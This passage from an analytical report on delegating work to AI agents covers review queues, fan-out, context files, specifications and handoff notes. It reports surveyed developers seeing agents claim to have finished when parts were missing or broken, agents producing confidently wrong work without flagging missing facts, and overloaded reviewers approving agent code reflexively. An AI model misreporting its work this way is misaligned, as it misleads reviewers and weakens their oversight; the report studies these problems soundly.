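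At the other extreme, the reviewer has to reconstruct the reasoning. To confirm a growth rate in the Polish report, the manager must find the source, work out whether it counts heat pumps sold or installed, decide which of those the board needs, and redo the calculation. Epoch's reviewer couldn't have found the flaw in the pilot experiment from the write-up alone, because the evidence was in the runs that returned nothing. As r grows toward h, the required success rate rises to 100%. With s = 15 and h = 180, delegating saves no time if the check takes 165 minutes, even if the agent is always right.

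The way a result fails also affects r. A reviewer needs only 5 minutes to reject a script that crashes. If all failures were that obvious, the average check in the example would take about 23 minutes instead of 45, and the saving would nearly double. Galiani and colleagues found that agents eliminate mostly obvious failures, which leaves fewer failures overall, but the remaining ones take longer to find.

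Some tasks are easy to check because the checker already knows the subject. An analyst who has followed the Polish market for ten years may spot an absurd figure at once, while a new hire may need an hour. The same task can therefore be worth delegating for the analyst but not for the new hire, which weakens the case for giving agents mainly to beginners.

### When agents improve faster than checkers

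*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) builds an economic theory on the difference between the cost of automating a task and the cost of verifying the result. The cost of automation falls quickly as computing power and recorded knowledge grow, but the cost of verification falls slowly, if at all, because it depends on human time and experience. The gap between what agents can do and what people can afford to check therefore widens.

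They sort work into four zones. Tasks that are cheap to automate and to verify can safely be automated at scale. Those that are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify carry what they call runaway risk. People keep the work that is hard to automate, which falls into two zones depending on whether anyone else can verify it. This helps explain why people first adopted AI for chat, images and short pieces of code, which they can judge in seconds.

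The break-even rule gives a similar result for one task. Even if p reaches 100%, the three-hour example still needs an hour of specifying and checking, so delegating it saves at most two hours. The example also shows the temptation that worries Catalini and colleagues, because someone who submits the agent's work unchecked saves 165 minutes every time. At p = 0.46, if every bad result takes up 1,800 minutes of somebody else's time, others lose an average of 972 minutes per task.

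Catalini and colleagues assume in their theory that verification remains limited by human time, which is only partly true. A test suite can check the thousandth version of a program as easily as the first, and people who report flaws to curl now often attach a working demonstration. Catalini and colleagues also urge companies to invest in verification, but warn that AI systems checking other AI systems may miss the same errors.

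People can also stop checking once an agent is reliable enough. In the example, a 45-minute check that catches nine failures in ten takes more time than it saves once p is above about 97%. Skipping the check would then be sensible even if the person who delegated the task bore the full consequences of every mistake. But it is hard to know that p is this high, because that takes a long record of careful checks on similar tasks.

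OpenAI's rising bills may be consistent with the other half of the theory, the falling cost of automation, because researchers may be paying less for each task but running many more. But a firm deciding whether to delegate a task now has to use the current price, which isn't close to zero for long tasks.

### The decisions an agent can't guess

Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, puts more weight on telling the agent what to do. Liang treats a task as a series of E small decisions. The agent can guess what the person wants for most of them, but a fraction ν (the Greek letter nu) are novel, which means that the person has to spell them out. Human effort H is the sum of specifying, checking, correcting and breaking the task into pieces. Each part grows in proportion to the number of decisions, so

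H = (ν + c_v + c_c + c_d) × E

where the three c terms are the checking, correction and decomposition effort per decision. A better agent reduces the number in brackets, but a task with twice as many decisions still takes twice the human effort.

In Liang's simulations, when 30% of decisions are novel, an ordinary agent needs 0.84 units of human effort per decision, where one unit is the effort of specifying a novel decision. A much more capable agent, which also catches most of its own mistakes, needs 0.36. Liang's settings imply that correction falls from 0.49 to 0.04 and checking from 0.05 to 0.02, while specifying stays at 0.30, so most of the remaining effort goes into saying what one wants.

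Liang acknowledges that the proportionality follows from the assumptions, so it matters how often they hold. Liang treats decisions as independent, but one sentence can settle dozens of them. "The board cares about existing houses" would have changed every chapter of the Polish report. Liang accepts that such sentences can greatly reduce the specification needed, but still expects it to grow almost in proportion to the task. Standing instructions that the agent reads before each task would also spread the effort of specification across tasks.

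Liang also assumes that checking means inspecting a fixed share of the output, and names automated tests and formal proofs as exceptions. Sampling is another. Estimating the error rate in a table of 50,000 similar entries requires checking hardly more entries than in a table of 5,000, though a sample won't find every mistake.

The argument also covers long tasks. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and failures are independent, 100 steps in a row succeed only 37% of the time, so someone has to keep checking. Independent failures would also mean that doubling a task's length squares its success rate. OpenAI's 46% for tasks of two to four hours would become 21% for four to eight hours, but the reported rate is 35%. In March, 23% would have become 5%, but the reported rate was 13%. Researchers may have delegated only the safer long tasks, and agents may have fixed some of their own mistakes.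 Differences in difficulty between tasks would also make the success rate fall less as length doubles. For the mix of easy and hard tasks described earlier, it would fall only from 46% to about 41%.

Liang adds that each further "nine" of reliability, say from 99% to 99.9% per step, takes about the same engineering effort, and concludes that the need for checkpoints falls only slowly as agents improve. However, the paper's formula implies that it falls quickly. To keep each stretch of work at least 80% reliable, a person has to check every 22 steps at 99% and every 223 steps at 99.9%. Each nine therefore cuts the number of checkpoints about tenfold, and at 99.9% a 100-step task would need none along the way.

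Even if human effort grows in proportion to the task, delegation can still be worthwhile, because doing the work by hand takes longer too. If h, s and r all double, the required success rate stays at one third. Better agents change which of s and r matters more. For the gift card fix, once a good test exists, most of the programmer's remaining time goes into explaining the rule for older cards. For the Polish report, the analyst can write a better request in ten minutes, but the manager still has to find out where the growth rate came from.

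## Matching agent output to the time reviewers have

The break-even rule covers one task at a time and leaves out waiting, which is reasonable while reviewers have time to spare. When a whole department sends agent output to the same few reviewers, the combined work can take more time than those reviewers have, even if each task is worth delegating on its own.

### Why a few more submissions can mean a long wait

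Suppose a team can review 10 submissions a day, or one every 48 minutes of an eight-hour day, and receives 8. In the simplest model of a queue,

average time in the system = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

where the time in the system is the review latency. Here it is 1/(10 − 8), or half a day. If agents increase arrivals by 23%, to 9.84 a day, it becomes 1/0.16, or 6.25 days. The average review still takes 48 minutes, and the rest is waiting. The average number of open submissions rises from 4 to about 62.

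The delay grows so fast because the team's spare capacity has shrunk from 2 reviews a day to 0.16. Submissions arrive in clumps and some take far longer to review than others, so even a team with spare time sometimes falls behind. A backlog of four that used to take two days to clear now takes 25, and by then another clump has probably arrived.

The model assumes that submissions arrive at random, that review times vary widely around a fixed average, and that the team works through one shared queue as if it were a single fast reviewer. Separate queues are slower. If two reviewers can each do 5 reviews a day and each receive 4 submissions a day in their own queue, a submission takes a full day on average from arrival to completed review, nearly twice as long as with a shared queue.

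Real delays usually grow less than the formula suggests. The formula gives a long-run average, and a queue this close to capacity takes years to reach it. After a month at 9.84 submissions a day, the backlog would be only about a quarter of the way to its long-run average of 62. When work piles up, people also skim, stay late, ask a colleague to help, or hold back submissions. And some teams have plenty of slack. With capacity for 20 reviews a day, the same 23% rise would increase the average delay from 40 minutes to 47. Measured review latency therefore reflects how people coped as well as how much work arrived.

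### When work comes back

Reviewers also have to recheck any work they send back. If 8 new submissions arrive each day and reviewers return 13% of everything they review, the total is 8/(1 − 0.13), or 9.2 reviews a day. If they return 25%, the total is 10.7, which is more than the team can do. A drop in quality can therefore overload reviewers even when the number of new submissions stays the same.

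The team reaches its limit when it returns 20% of the submissions it reviews. At 13%, each trip through the queue takes about 1.2 days instead of half a day. At 25%, the team does 10 reviews a day but accepts only 7.5 submissions, so the backlog grows by one submission every two days.

That assumes a second review takes as long as the first. For the gift card fix, the first review took 25 minutes and the second took 10. If every repeat review took 40% as long as the first, a 25% return rate would bring the total workload to only about 9.1 full reviews a day, which the team could manage. But an agent may respond to one comment by rewriting half the change, and then the reviewer has to start again.

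Automatic resubmission makes this worse. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes the same problem in computing services, where unrestricted retries add load just when capacity has fallen. One remedy there is to reserve some capacity for recovery. A review team could likewise keep an hour a day for returned work, so nearly finished changes don't wait behind new ones.

Authors could stop some of this work before it reaches a reviewer. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents, 41% said they often saw an agent claim to have finished when parts were missing or broken. An author who opens the result before submitting it will probably at least notice the missing parts.

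### How many agents one person can run

Robotics researchers have long studied how many machines one person can keep working at once, which they call fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, set out an early version of the rule. Applied to agents, it is

agents per person = (time an agent runs alone / time it needs from the person) + 1

If an agent runs alone for 50 minutes and then needs 10 minutes of direction, the rule gives 6 agents per person, because the person has time to direct five others while one runs. If the person must also check each result, and direction and checking together take 30 minutes, the rule gives 2.7. Doubling the time the agent can run alone, to 100 minutes, would raise that only to 4.3.

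An author who leaves the checking to colleagues can still run six agents. If each hour-long cycle ended in a submission, that author would send 48 submissions a day to a team that can review 10.

These figures are upper limits, because a person running six agents in this example is busy every minute. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which operators performed significantly worse when busy more than 70% of the time. To stay below 70%, the person could run at most four agents that need 10 minutes each, or one that needs 30, since two of those would take up 75% of the person's time.

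Cummings and Mitchell also add waiting time to the bottom of the fraction. An agent may wait because the person is busy with another one or hasn't noticed that it stopped. If the wait averages 15 minutes, the 6 in the example falls to 3. They tested this with a simulation in which one operator supervised four military drones. Including the waits cut the predicted capacity by up to 67%, mainly because operators didn't notice when a drone needed attention.

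The loss from waiting is probably smaller for office work. An unattended drone can miss its target or crash, while a coding agent waiting for an answer usually delays only its own task. An agent that misunderstands the task and keeps working causes a bigger loss than one that waits, because it spends money and gives someone more to read.

The number of agents a person can run at once, called fan-out, also depends on how long the person thinks each agent can work alone. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) found that the two most common fan-out models overestimate how many robots a person can run. Its own model separates how long a robot can work alone from how long the person thinks it can. If an agent can work alone for 50 minutes but a person interrupts it after every 20 minutes of work, for 10 minutes each time, the person's fan-out is 3.

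Olsen and Goodrich suggest finding the limit by trial, adding robots until the group stops getting more done. A team could do the same with agents, provided it counts accepted results rather than submissions. The work itself can also set the limit, because agents editing the same files get in each other's way, as robots do in a crowded space.

### What switching costs

The fan-out rule treats the time a person spends directing each agent as fixed, but Olsen and Goodrich expect it to rise with the number of robots, because the person has to remember what each one is doing. If running six agents raises that time from 10 minutes to 15 per agent, the rule gives only 4.3 agents.

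In *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi et al. (2026) interviewed 14 colleagues at Microsoft Research who regularly run several coding agents at once. Eight said they usually ran three. All 14 described extra work in coordinating and monitoring the agents. They forgot what they had asked an agent to do, or came back to find it waiting for an answer to a question they hadn't seen. One interviewee found that when agents worked on overlapping parts of a project, reconciling the results took longer than doing the tasks one after another would have.

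Long and colleagues then built a tool that plans which tasks can run side by side, keeps a log of each session and shows which agent needs attention. Sixteen developers tried to complete six small programming tasks in 20 minutes, once with the tool and once without. With the tool, they finished an average of 5.7 tasks, compared with 4.2 without it, and the average peak number of agents running at once was 3.3 rather than 2.3. They also reported that keeping track took less effort and switching was less disruptive.

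Better displays can make it easier to run several agents, but each additional agent produces another result to check. The experiment left out this time-consuming work, since participants didn't have to review code or merge anything. They also didn't feel significantly more in control with the tool or more successful at redirecting an agent that had gone wrong.

Agents also do worse when they switch between tasks. *Switch-SWE* (2026) tested seven coding agents on tasks interrupted by other unfinished tasks in the same session. All seven completed fewer of the tasks and cost more. In one tool, giving an agent only the history relevant to its current task, with a short summary of its progress, recovered 5.5 to 15.5 percentage points of the completion rate. A simpler precaution is to use a separate session for each task, which many of the people Long and colleagues interviewed already did.

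Questions from agents also form a queue. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models one person who is only sometimes available and can answer at most one question per period. If one agent asks something it could have looked up, another may have to wait with a question only the person can answer. An analyst running a single agent on the Polish report may be happy for it to ask about every doubtful figure, but with five reports under way, those questions would probably delay the other four.

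Some evidence comes from outside software, though it concerns AI tools, not agents. Fortune (2026) describes a Boston Consulting Group survey of 1,488 full-time US workers. Workers who used up to three AI tools reported higher productivity, while those who used four or more reported a steep drop. People with fragmented jobs may need more tools, so the survey doesn't show that adding a fourth tool caused the drop.

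### How overload shows

Longer waits are the easiest sign to notice that reviewers are overloaded, but they can disappear as the problem gets worse, because skimming or skipping reviews also shortens the queue. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for the point at which agents produce more than people can examine and approval becomes a reflex. Saturation can last a long time before a serious mistake gets through.

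In the survey of 203 developers, 69% agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up with agent-written code. Half said they sometimes approve code they don't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Developers who found it more demanding to monitor agents while doing other work were somewhat more likely to report approving code this way. Participants came from social media and a paid survey site, and only 203 of 583 submissions were kept after screening, so the percentages are a rough guide at best.

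Records of actual reviews are more informative. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, examined 2,135 public code repositories belonging to AI developers and larger organisations with AI projects. They compared early 2024, before coding agents were in use, with the nine months to June 2026. The table leaves out 42 accounts that submit pull requests in bulk, and its last two rows are calculated from the study's totals.

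| | Early 2024 | June 2026, no AI use detected | June 2026, AI use detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged pull requests that a second person reviewed | 77% | 79% | 71% |
| Human comments per thousand lines | 4.0 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Lines per reviewed pull request | 366 | 603 | 772 |
| Human comments per reviewed pull request | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

People were about as likely as before to review a pull request, but they left less than half as many comments per line. Much of this drop is because pull requests got bigger, as comments per pull request fell by only about a quarter. Monthly comments roughly doubled, while the amount of reviewed code grew almost fivefold. Some of that growth comes from repositories that became active later, but comments per line fell about as much in the 332 repositories that were active throughout.

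The bulk accounts, which each merged at least 300 pull requests in a quarter, look much worse. People reviewed about half of these accounts' merged pull requests in early 2024 and 20% in June 2026. But in the repositories active throughout that period, the June figure was 44%, so newer repositories account for most of the fall. Bodkin and colleagues defined bulk accounts by volume alone, so some of the pull requests may be routine updates that didn't need review.

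Comments are also an imperfect measure of attention. A reviewer can read a good change closely and have nothing to say, and automated checks may now catch the small things that people used to comment on. The line counts include generated and copied code that nobody would read in detail, and the comment counts leave out review summaries. By October 2025, when detectable AI use was still rare, comments on pull requests with no detected AI use had fallen by more than a quarter. Undetected AI use might explain that, or reviewing habits may have been changing anyway. The data are consistent with reviewers spreading their attention more thinly, but don't prove it.

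Bodkin and colleagues propose a more direct test: independent auditors ask the people responsible for a piece of work to explain it without help from AI. If people can't explain a quarter of the pieces of work, auditing 17 chosen at random has a 99% chance of finding at least one they can't explain. Nobody has tried the full procedure yet. A team could do a small version by picking one accepted change a week and asking whoever approved it how it works.

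### Comparing the responses

A team can limit how much work is open at once, cap the size of each submission, pay for more reviewing, or slow the agents down. The table applies each option to the earlier example, in which agents make 9.84 submissions a day and reviewers can check 10.

| Response | Average time in the system | Submissions reviewed per day |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.25 days | 9.84 |
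| Allow at most 10 open submissions | 0.54 days | 9.0 |
| Cap size so that every review takes 48 minutes | 3.2 days | 9.84 |
| Add 48 minutes of reviewing a day | 0.86 days | 9.84 |
| Slow the agents to 9 submissions a day | 1 day | 9.0 |

Limiting open work and slowing the agents to a fixed rate both get nine submissions a day through review, but the limit nearly halves the delay. The limit holds work back only when the queue is full, while a fixed rate also holds it back when reviewers have nothing to do. The limit also adjusts by itself when a reviewer goes on holiday.

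The 0.54-day figure holds only if work that finds the queue full never enters it. If authors let their agents keep working and store the finished results on their own computers, those results are still waiting for review, but in a queue nobody can see. The limit therefore has to apply before an agent starts. People who reach it need other work, and reviewing a colleague's submission is the obvious choice because it also frees a place in the queue. A per-person limit, such as curl's two open pull requests, stops one heavy user from filling the queue, but the total can still grow with the number of users.

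A post on tianpan.co, a software engineering blog, proposes giving each agent and each author a daily or weekly budget of review time. When the budget runs out, the work waits, the agent slows down, or the agent has to combine its changes into one larger pull request. The last option seems unwise, since 55% of developers in the *From Delegation to Action Approval* survey said that large changes or changes across many files were hard to review.

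Capping the size of submissions helps even when the total amount of reading stays the same, because one large submission no longer delays all the others waiting for review. But reviewers also need time to get oriented in each submission. If that takes 10 minutes and the reading takes 40 in total, splitting one change into five raises the review time from 50 minutes to 90. Agents can split work quickly, so a cap on size without a limit on open work may just produce more submissions. For the Polish report, the analyst could send the market-size chapter first. If the manager finds that it counts the wrong kind of sales, the agent can correct that before writing the chapters that depend on it.

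Paying for 48 more minutes of reviewing looks like good value in the table. At $100 an hour, it costs $80 and cuts the average wait by more than five days. But it is hard to find a reviewer who knows the work well enough, and that person's own projects will slow down. The improvement also may not last, because another 23% rise would bring arrivals to 12.1 a day, above the new capacity of 11. Giving some submissions less review would also free up time, but the team would have to decide which ones can safely get less.

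Slowing an agent down has little value in itself. Olsen and Goodrich point out that a person can leave a slower robot alone for longer, which raises fan-out without getting the robot to its destination any sooner. Slowing down makes more sense if the agent uses the extra time to test its work. In the example with 8 new submissions a day, reducing the share sent back from 25% to 13% replaces a growing backlog with a wait of about 1.2 days per review, without anyone spending more time reviewing.

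For most teams, a limit on open work is probably the best place to start, because it costs little and is easy to reverse. If the queue is still full most days and the team is turning away work it wants, it has a good reason to pay for more reviewing.

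## Giving the agent context before it starts

A limit on open work controls how many results reach reviewers, but each result still takes just as long to check. Giving the agent more context at the start can shorten the check, because the agent makes fewer guesses that the reviewer has to find and undo.

### How a missing fact becomes review work

An agent that lacks a fact it needs often carries on without it. In *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026) built programming tasks that depended on eight values stored in separate files, then removed some or all of the values. In the typical trial, the agent failed exactly the four tests that relied on each missing value, and the rest of its work was fine. When all eight values were missing, Claude Opus stopped and said so in all eight trials, and Claude Sonnet did so in two of eight. GPT-5, running in Codex,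 never did and confidently produced wrong work every time.

The reviewer then has what looks like a finished result, with no sign of which parts the agent guessed. Suppose the online shop calculates tax on the whole order and rounds once, because its accounting software does the same, but nobody has written this down. The agent that fixes the gift card tax rounds the tax on each item instead, which is also reasonable. At 8% tax, three items at $4.95 carry 39.6 cents of tax each, so rounding item by item gives $1.20 and rounding once gives $1.19. The tests pass because they only use single-item orders, and the reviewer approves the change after 25 minutes.

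Two weeks later, the bookkeeper spends 90 minutes working out why several hundred orders are a cent off. The programmer takes 30 minutes to redo the calculation and the reviewer takes 10 to reread it, so the unstated rule has created 130 minutes of work. Stating it in the request would have taken one minute, but people who have worked at the shop for years may no longer notice it.

The agent could in principle have learned the rule from the shop's other code. Mohammadi and colleagues tested whether agents learn this way, using choices such as storing money in whole cents or as fractions. Agents always used the better form when a written standard asked for it, but did so 33% of the time when only the existing code showed it.

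### Specifications and acceptance tests

A specification states what must be true of the finished result, and an acceptance test checks one of those statements. For the gift card fix, the programmer could write "round once, on the order total" and add a test order of three $4.95 items with $1.19 tax. Writing the specification and tests for the whole fix might take 15 minutes, plus a few more whenever the tax rules change. The reviewer no longer has to work out whether the code handles the listed cases, but still has to consider which cases are missing.

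For the Polish report, the analyst could define the market as heat pumps installed, not sold, and require a source and page number for every figure. The manager would still have to check the figures, but wouldn't have to decide afterwards what should have been counted. Writing some of these instructions is unavoidable if, as Liang's model assumes, only a person can make the novel decisions.

More detailed task descriptions do seem to help. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite the descriptions in SWE-bench, a standard set of real programming problems, to spell out the expected behaviour. GPT-5.2's success rate rose from 57.0% to 70.8%, and a smaller model's rose from 30.3% to 46.9%. By the break-even rule, a gain of 14 percentage points on a three-hour task saves 25 minutes on average, so a person could spend that long on the description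 without losing time. But the model that rewrote the descriptions had seen the correct fixes, though it was told not to reveal them, so someone describing new work will probably gain less.

A short list of general rules can also prevent known mistakes. In *Specification Before Generation*, Dhuri (2026) gave five models 50 programming tasks, with and without a 267-word specification that covered things like money, time zones and passwords. With the specification, all five made fewer of the mistakes Dhuri's checks looked for, by an average of 0.16 to 0.70 per task. The checks were built around the same rules, so this result mainly shows that models follow the rules they are given. An independent security scanner provided more convincing evidence. It found 53 medium or serious problems in the code written without the specification and 11 in the code written with it.

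Dhuri had already written a book recommending this method, but registered the analysis in advance and published every output. Dhuri also cites a study by Garg in which telling the model to reason first gave much of the same benefit on easy tasks, without a specification.

### Approving a plan first

Some agents can propose a list of steps and wait for a person to approve it. Reading the plan might take five or ten minutes, and the plan needs no upkeep after the task is done. The reviewer can check early whether the agent understood the request and chose a reasonable approach, such as counting installed heat pumps for the Polish report.

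People often skim the agent's plan. Six of the people interviewed for *Waypoint* (2026) described skimming, limiting their reading time or letting plans through. One read at most a page, and another was so used to confirmation requests that they pressed Enter out of habit. They often checked whether the agent had understood the request, but not whether its plan would work. One had seen an agent explain the requirements correctly and then leave some of them out of the code.

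Approving a plan can also make people less careful with the result. Another participant barely reviewed the finished code after seeing it in the plan, though the plan helped identify the parts worth inspecting. Such selective review saves time only if the agent did what it proposed, which the plan can't show.

More specific questions might help. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) suggests commenting on individual weak steps. It gives the example of asking the agent to record evidence for each important claim before drafting, which would suit the Polish report well. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) describes a workflow where the agent must ask about any unresolved choice with important consequences before doing work that depends on the answer. The manager could then answer one question instead of searching a long plan for the doubtful step.

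Finding out whether plan approval saves time overall would take a comparison of similar tasks with and without it, which interviews can't provide. For now, plan approval seems most worthwhile for long tasks where a wrong approach would waste hours. For a small fix, reading the plan may take as long as reading the result.

### Do context files help?

A context file holds standing instructions that an agent reads at the start of every session. In software, it is usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, and more than 60,000 public projects have one. A person can write a useful page in an hour or two, but then has to revise it whenever the project changes. The file can cover points that come up in every review, such as whether the agent ran the right tests or followed the naming rules. The heat pump firm's file might include the board's preference for figures in euros and sources in footnotes,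 but it wouldn't include the purpose of the Polish report.

Gloaguen and colleagues also ran the most thorough test of these files. They built 138 tasks from bug fixes and new features in 12 lesser-known Python projects whose developers had added context files. Four agents attempted each task with no context file, with one written by a model, and with the developers' own. An attempt counted as a success if the code passed all the tests. The averages in the table are calculated from the study's results.

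| Agent's model | No file | Model-written file | Developers' file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | 73.2% | 65.2% | 70.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.2% | 68.1% | 68.1% |
| GPT-5.1 mini | 54.3% | 50.7% | 55.8% |
| Qwen3 30B | 45.7% | 47.1% | 53.6% |
| Average success | 59.6% | 57.8% | 62.0% |
| Average cost per task | $0.46 | $0.56 | $0.55 |

Neither developer-written nor model-written context files made a statistically significant difference to the success rate compared with having no file. The developers' files did significantly better than the model-written ones, though, by about four percentage points. On 300 tasks from well-known projects, model-written files again had almost no effect on success and raised the cost by 20%.

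The agents generally followed the instructions in the files. They ran more tests and searched more of the project, which explains the extra cost, but they didn't find the relevant code any sooner. The model-written files seem mostly to have repeated the project's documentation. When Gloaguen and colleagues removed that documentation, the model-written files raised the success rate by 2.7 points on average and did better than the developers' files. A project with little documentation may therefore benefit from a model-written file.

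The extra ten cents per task would pay for about four seconds of a reviewer's time at $100 an hour. But the median OpenAI researcher's usage comes to $2,400 a day at list prices, so a 20% increase would add $480 a day.

*On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (Lulla, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that context files made an agent faster. Across 124 small code changes, the median run took 29% less time with the file and produced 17% less output. However, the median total amount of text the agent read and wrote hardly changed, and the study didn't test whether the code was correct.

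Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, tested two agents on up to 17 tasks and found that context files had no measurable effect on success, though a study that small could easily miss a large effect. In the near misses Khatri examined, the agent had built something badly, and no fact about the project would have prevented that. One file contained a useful warning that the full set of tests took more than 20 minutes. With the warning, Claude ran them an average of 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7 and finished about a quarter sooner. That result comes from only a few tasks, but it fits a finding cited in *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) that rules naming a concrete command or location account for most of the gains. The same paper cites an experiment in which random rules helped as much as carefully chosen ones.

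None of these experiments measured how long review took. A file that gets agents to follow the naming rules could make code easier to review without changing any test results. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) offers some indirect evidence. After open-source projects adopted agents as their first AI coding tool, code complexity rose by 53% in projects with no AI configuration files and by 27% in projects that had them. But teams that write such files may be more careful in general, or use better models, so the files may not be the cause of the smaller increase.

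It seems sensible to start with a short file and add to it after reviews. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026) quotes Anthropic's advice to update the file when the agent makes the same mistake twice, or when a review reveals something the agent should have known. Under that advice, the shop's rounding rule would go into the file after the bookkeeper's first complaint.

### Notes between sessions

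An agent may start a new session without anything it learned in the last one. Suppose the agent working on the Polish report rejects a vendor's sales figure on Monday because it includes air conditioners. On Tuesday, in a new session, the agent finds the same figure and uses it. A few lines of notes on what the agent decided, why, and what is left to do would prevent this. The agent can draft the notes, but the analyst should spend perhaps five minutes checking them at each break, because the agent will repeat any error in later sessions. The manager then has fewer contradictions between chapters to sort out.

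There is little direct evidence on how much such notes help. Mohammadi and colleagues call it a "handoff gap" when one agent has a fact but doesn't pass it to the agent doing the work. In a small test, Codex completed a task with tightly connected parts in two of six attempts when several agents shared the work, and in all three attempts when one agent did everything. Splitting the work did no harm when the fixes were independent, so notes are probably most useful when later parts of a task have to agree with earlier ones.

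Staying in one session avoids the handoff, but agents may follow instructions less reliably as the session goes on. McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, told Claude Code to put a specific comment in every function it wrote. The odds that it complied fell by about 5.6% with each additional function, though not steadily. Mohammadi and colleagues saw no such decline when they gave agents sixteen rules followed by up to 96 unrelated tasks, but they ran only seven trials.

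Jarmak recommends keeping the full record of each session and writing the notes separately. If the agent overwrites its only record with a summary, any detail missing from the summary is lost.

### A company that built with agents from the start

A Place for Mom, a US company that helps families find care for older relatives, has used agents to build a platform called Grace from the start. According to AAIF, an industry foundation for AI agents, the team produced 3,478 pull requests in ten months and merged 2,822 (81%). The team gave the agents persistent context and structured plans, and put their changes through ten stages of AI review.

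The figures are self-reported and have no comparison group. AAIF published them in an article promoting a conference where one of the company's engineers was due to speak. An 81% merge rate isn't unusual. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues cite a study in which maintainers merged 84% of agents' pull requests. The rate doesn't show how much time people spent on the 2,822 merged changes or the 656 others, or whether the context and plans reduced that time.

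The engineer, Austin Brown, also says that an engineer can now ship in two hours what used to take two days, without understanding it well enough to debug it at 2 a.m. Brown calls this "comprehension debt". Giving the agent more context about the project doesn't solve this, because somebody still has to learn what the agent built.

### When the instructions cause the problem

Context files go out of date because people rarely revise them. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that 73.8% of AI configuration files in 441 company projects had never changed after they were added.

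*When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents fixed bugs when each of three outdated instructions from real projects was left alone, corrected or deleted. One instruction told agents to run tests in a folder that had since moved. Agents used the old location in 78 of 80 runs and still fixed the bug in 79. But Claude Sonnet 5.5 took about two more steps per run than with the corrected instruction, an increase of a third. In 19 of its 40 runs, the first check after the fix ran no tests, although the system reported that the command had succeeded.

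The agents mentioned the wrong folder in their final reports in only 20 of those 78 runs. No agent corrected a context file in any of the study's 732 runs, so the next session would run into the same problem. Correcting the line removed Sonnet's extra steps, but deleting it didn't, because Sonnet then had to work out how to run the tests.

An outdated coding standard does more damage because following it causes no error for the agent to recover from. Mohammadi and colleagues found that agents never used the better form when the standard specified the worse one, but used it 33% of the time when they had no standard. If nobody has time to correct an outdated rule, deleting it is better than leaving it in.

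Agents can also apply a rule much more strictly than its author intended. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) built 40 small projects whose context file specified one convention while the working code used another. Agents followed the file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but usually followed the file anyway. Codex rewrote existing code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and the project's tests then failed in 17 of those. A reviewer expecting one new feature would also have had to review a median of 198 deleted lines across nine files.

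Xu and Wu blame the way models rank what they read. Models treat the context file as an instruction and existing code as information, which they learn to give less weight so that malicious text in a file can't redirect them. Adding one sentence to the user's own instructions, telling the agent to follow the code when the two conflict and to report the conflict, raised the share of choices that matched the code from 4.2% to 91.4% and stopped the rewriting. But they only tested projects where the context file was out of date. If a team is deliberately replacing an old convention, adding the same sentence would tell agents to keep using it.

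The length of a context file seems to matter less than people assume. McMillan found no detectable difference in compliance between files of 25 and 500 lines, although a common guideline is to stay under about 300. Gloaguen and colleagues found no clear link between length and either success or cost. Cost depends more on the instructions in the file. When the same researchers removed the testing instructions from model-written files, GPT-5.2's cost on the 138 tasks fell by 21%, with no significant change in success. A long file does take people more time to keep accurate, so a team could start by deleting anything that repeats the project's documentation.

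## Writing the handoff from agent to reviewer

Context files and specifications give the agent some of what people already know. When the agent finishes, somebody has to inform the reviewer, who didn't see the work happen. A handoff note accompanies the result and describes its purpose, assumptions, evidence and gaps. In software, it is usually the pull request description. For the Polish report, it could be half a page in the email to the manager.

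An agent can draft such a note in seconds. The author still has to correct it and add information the agent had no access to, which might take ten minutes for a small change.

### What the note should contain

The handoff note should start with the purpose, because a reviewer who doesn't know what problem the author was solving can only judge whether the code runs. It should then give the main decisions, with the reasons and any alternatives the author rejected. Assumptions should be listed separately because somebody has to check them. For example, a manager can accept or dispute the decision to count installed heat pumps, but somebody has to check the assumption that a vendor's sales figure excludes air conditioners.

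Evidence is a record of what somebody ran or looked up, on which version and with what result. "All tests pass" is weak evidence if no test involves a gift card. The note should also list what nobody checked, or the reviewer may assume that somebody did. The reviewer also needs to know who understands the result well enough to answer questions, and which parts the agent wrote. An agent that wrote both the code and its tests may have made the same mistake in both.

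Rahman and colleagues also asked the practitioners they surveyed which two things, if included with a change, would most help a reviewer work efficiently. For human pull requests, 70% chose a clear statement of intent and constraints. This was also the top choice for AI pull requests, but at only 48%. The share choosing a summary of what AI generated and what a person edited rose from 12% for human pull requests to 36% for AI ones, and the share choosing an explicit statement of ownership rose from 16% to 34%. Because respondents could choose only two items, some may have dropped intent to make room for these, even if they thought it mattered just as much.

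Listing the gaps can delay an author's merge. In the same survey, 44% said they would block an AI pull request if one part was probably right but they couldn't verify it in time, and 5.5% said they would approve it and record the doubt. For human work, 19% would block it and 20% would approve it. An author in a hurry therefore has a reason to leave the gaps out. A team that wants honest notes could agree in advance which kinds of gap don't hold up a merge.

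### Two notes for the same change

Suppose the shop's mistake was to charge sales tax when customers buy a gift card, as well as when they spend it. The agent fixes this and writes the following description:

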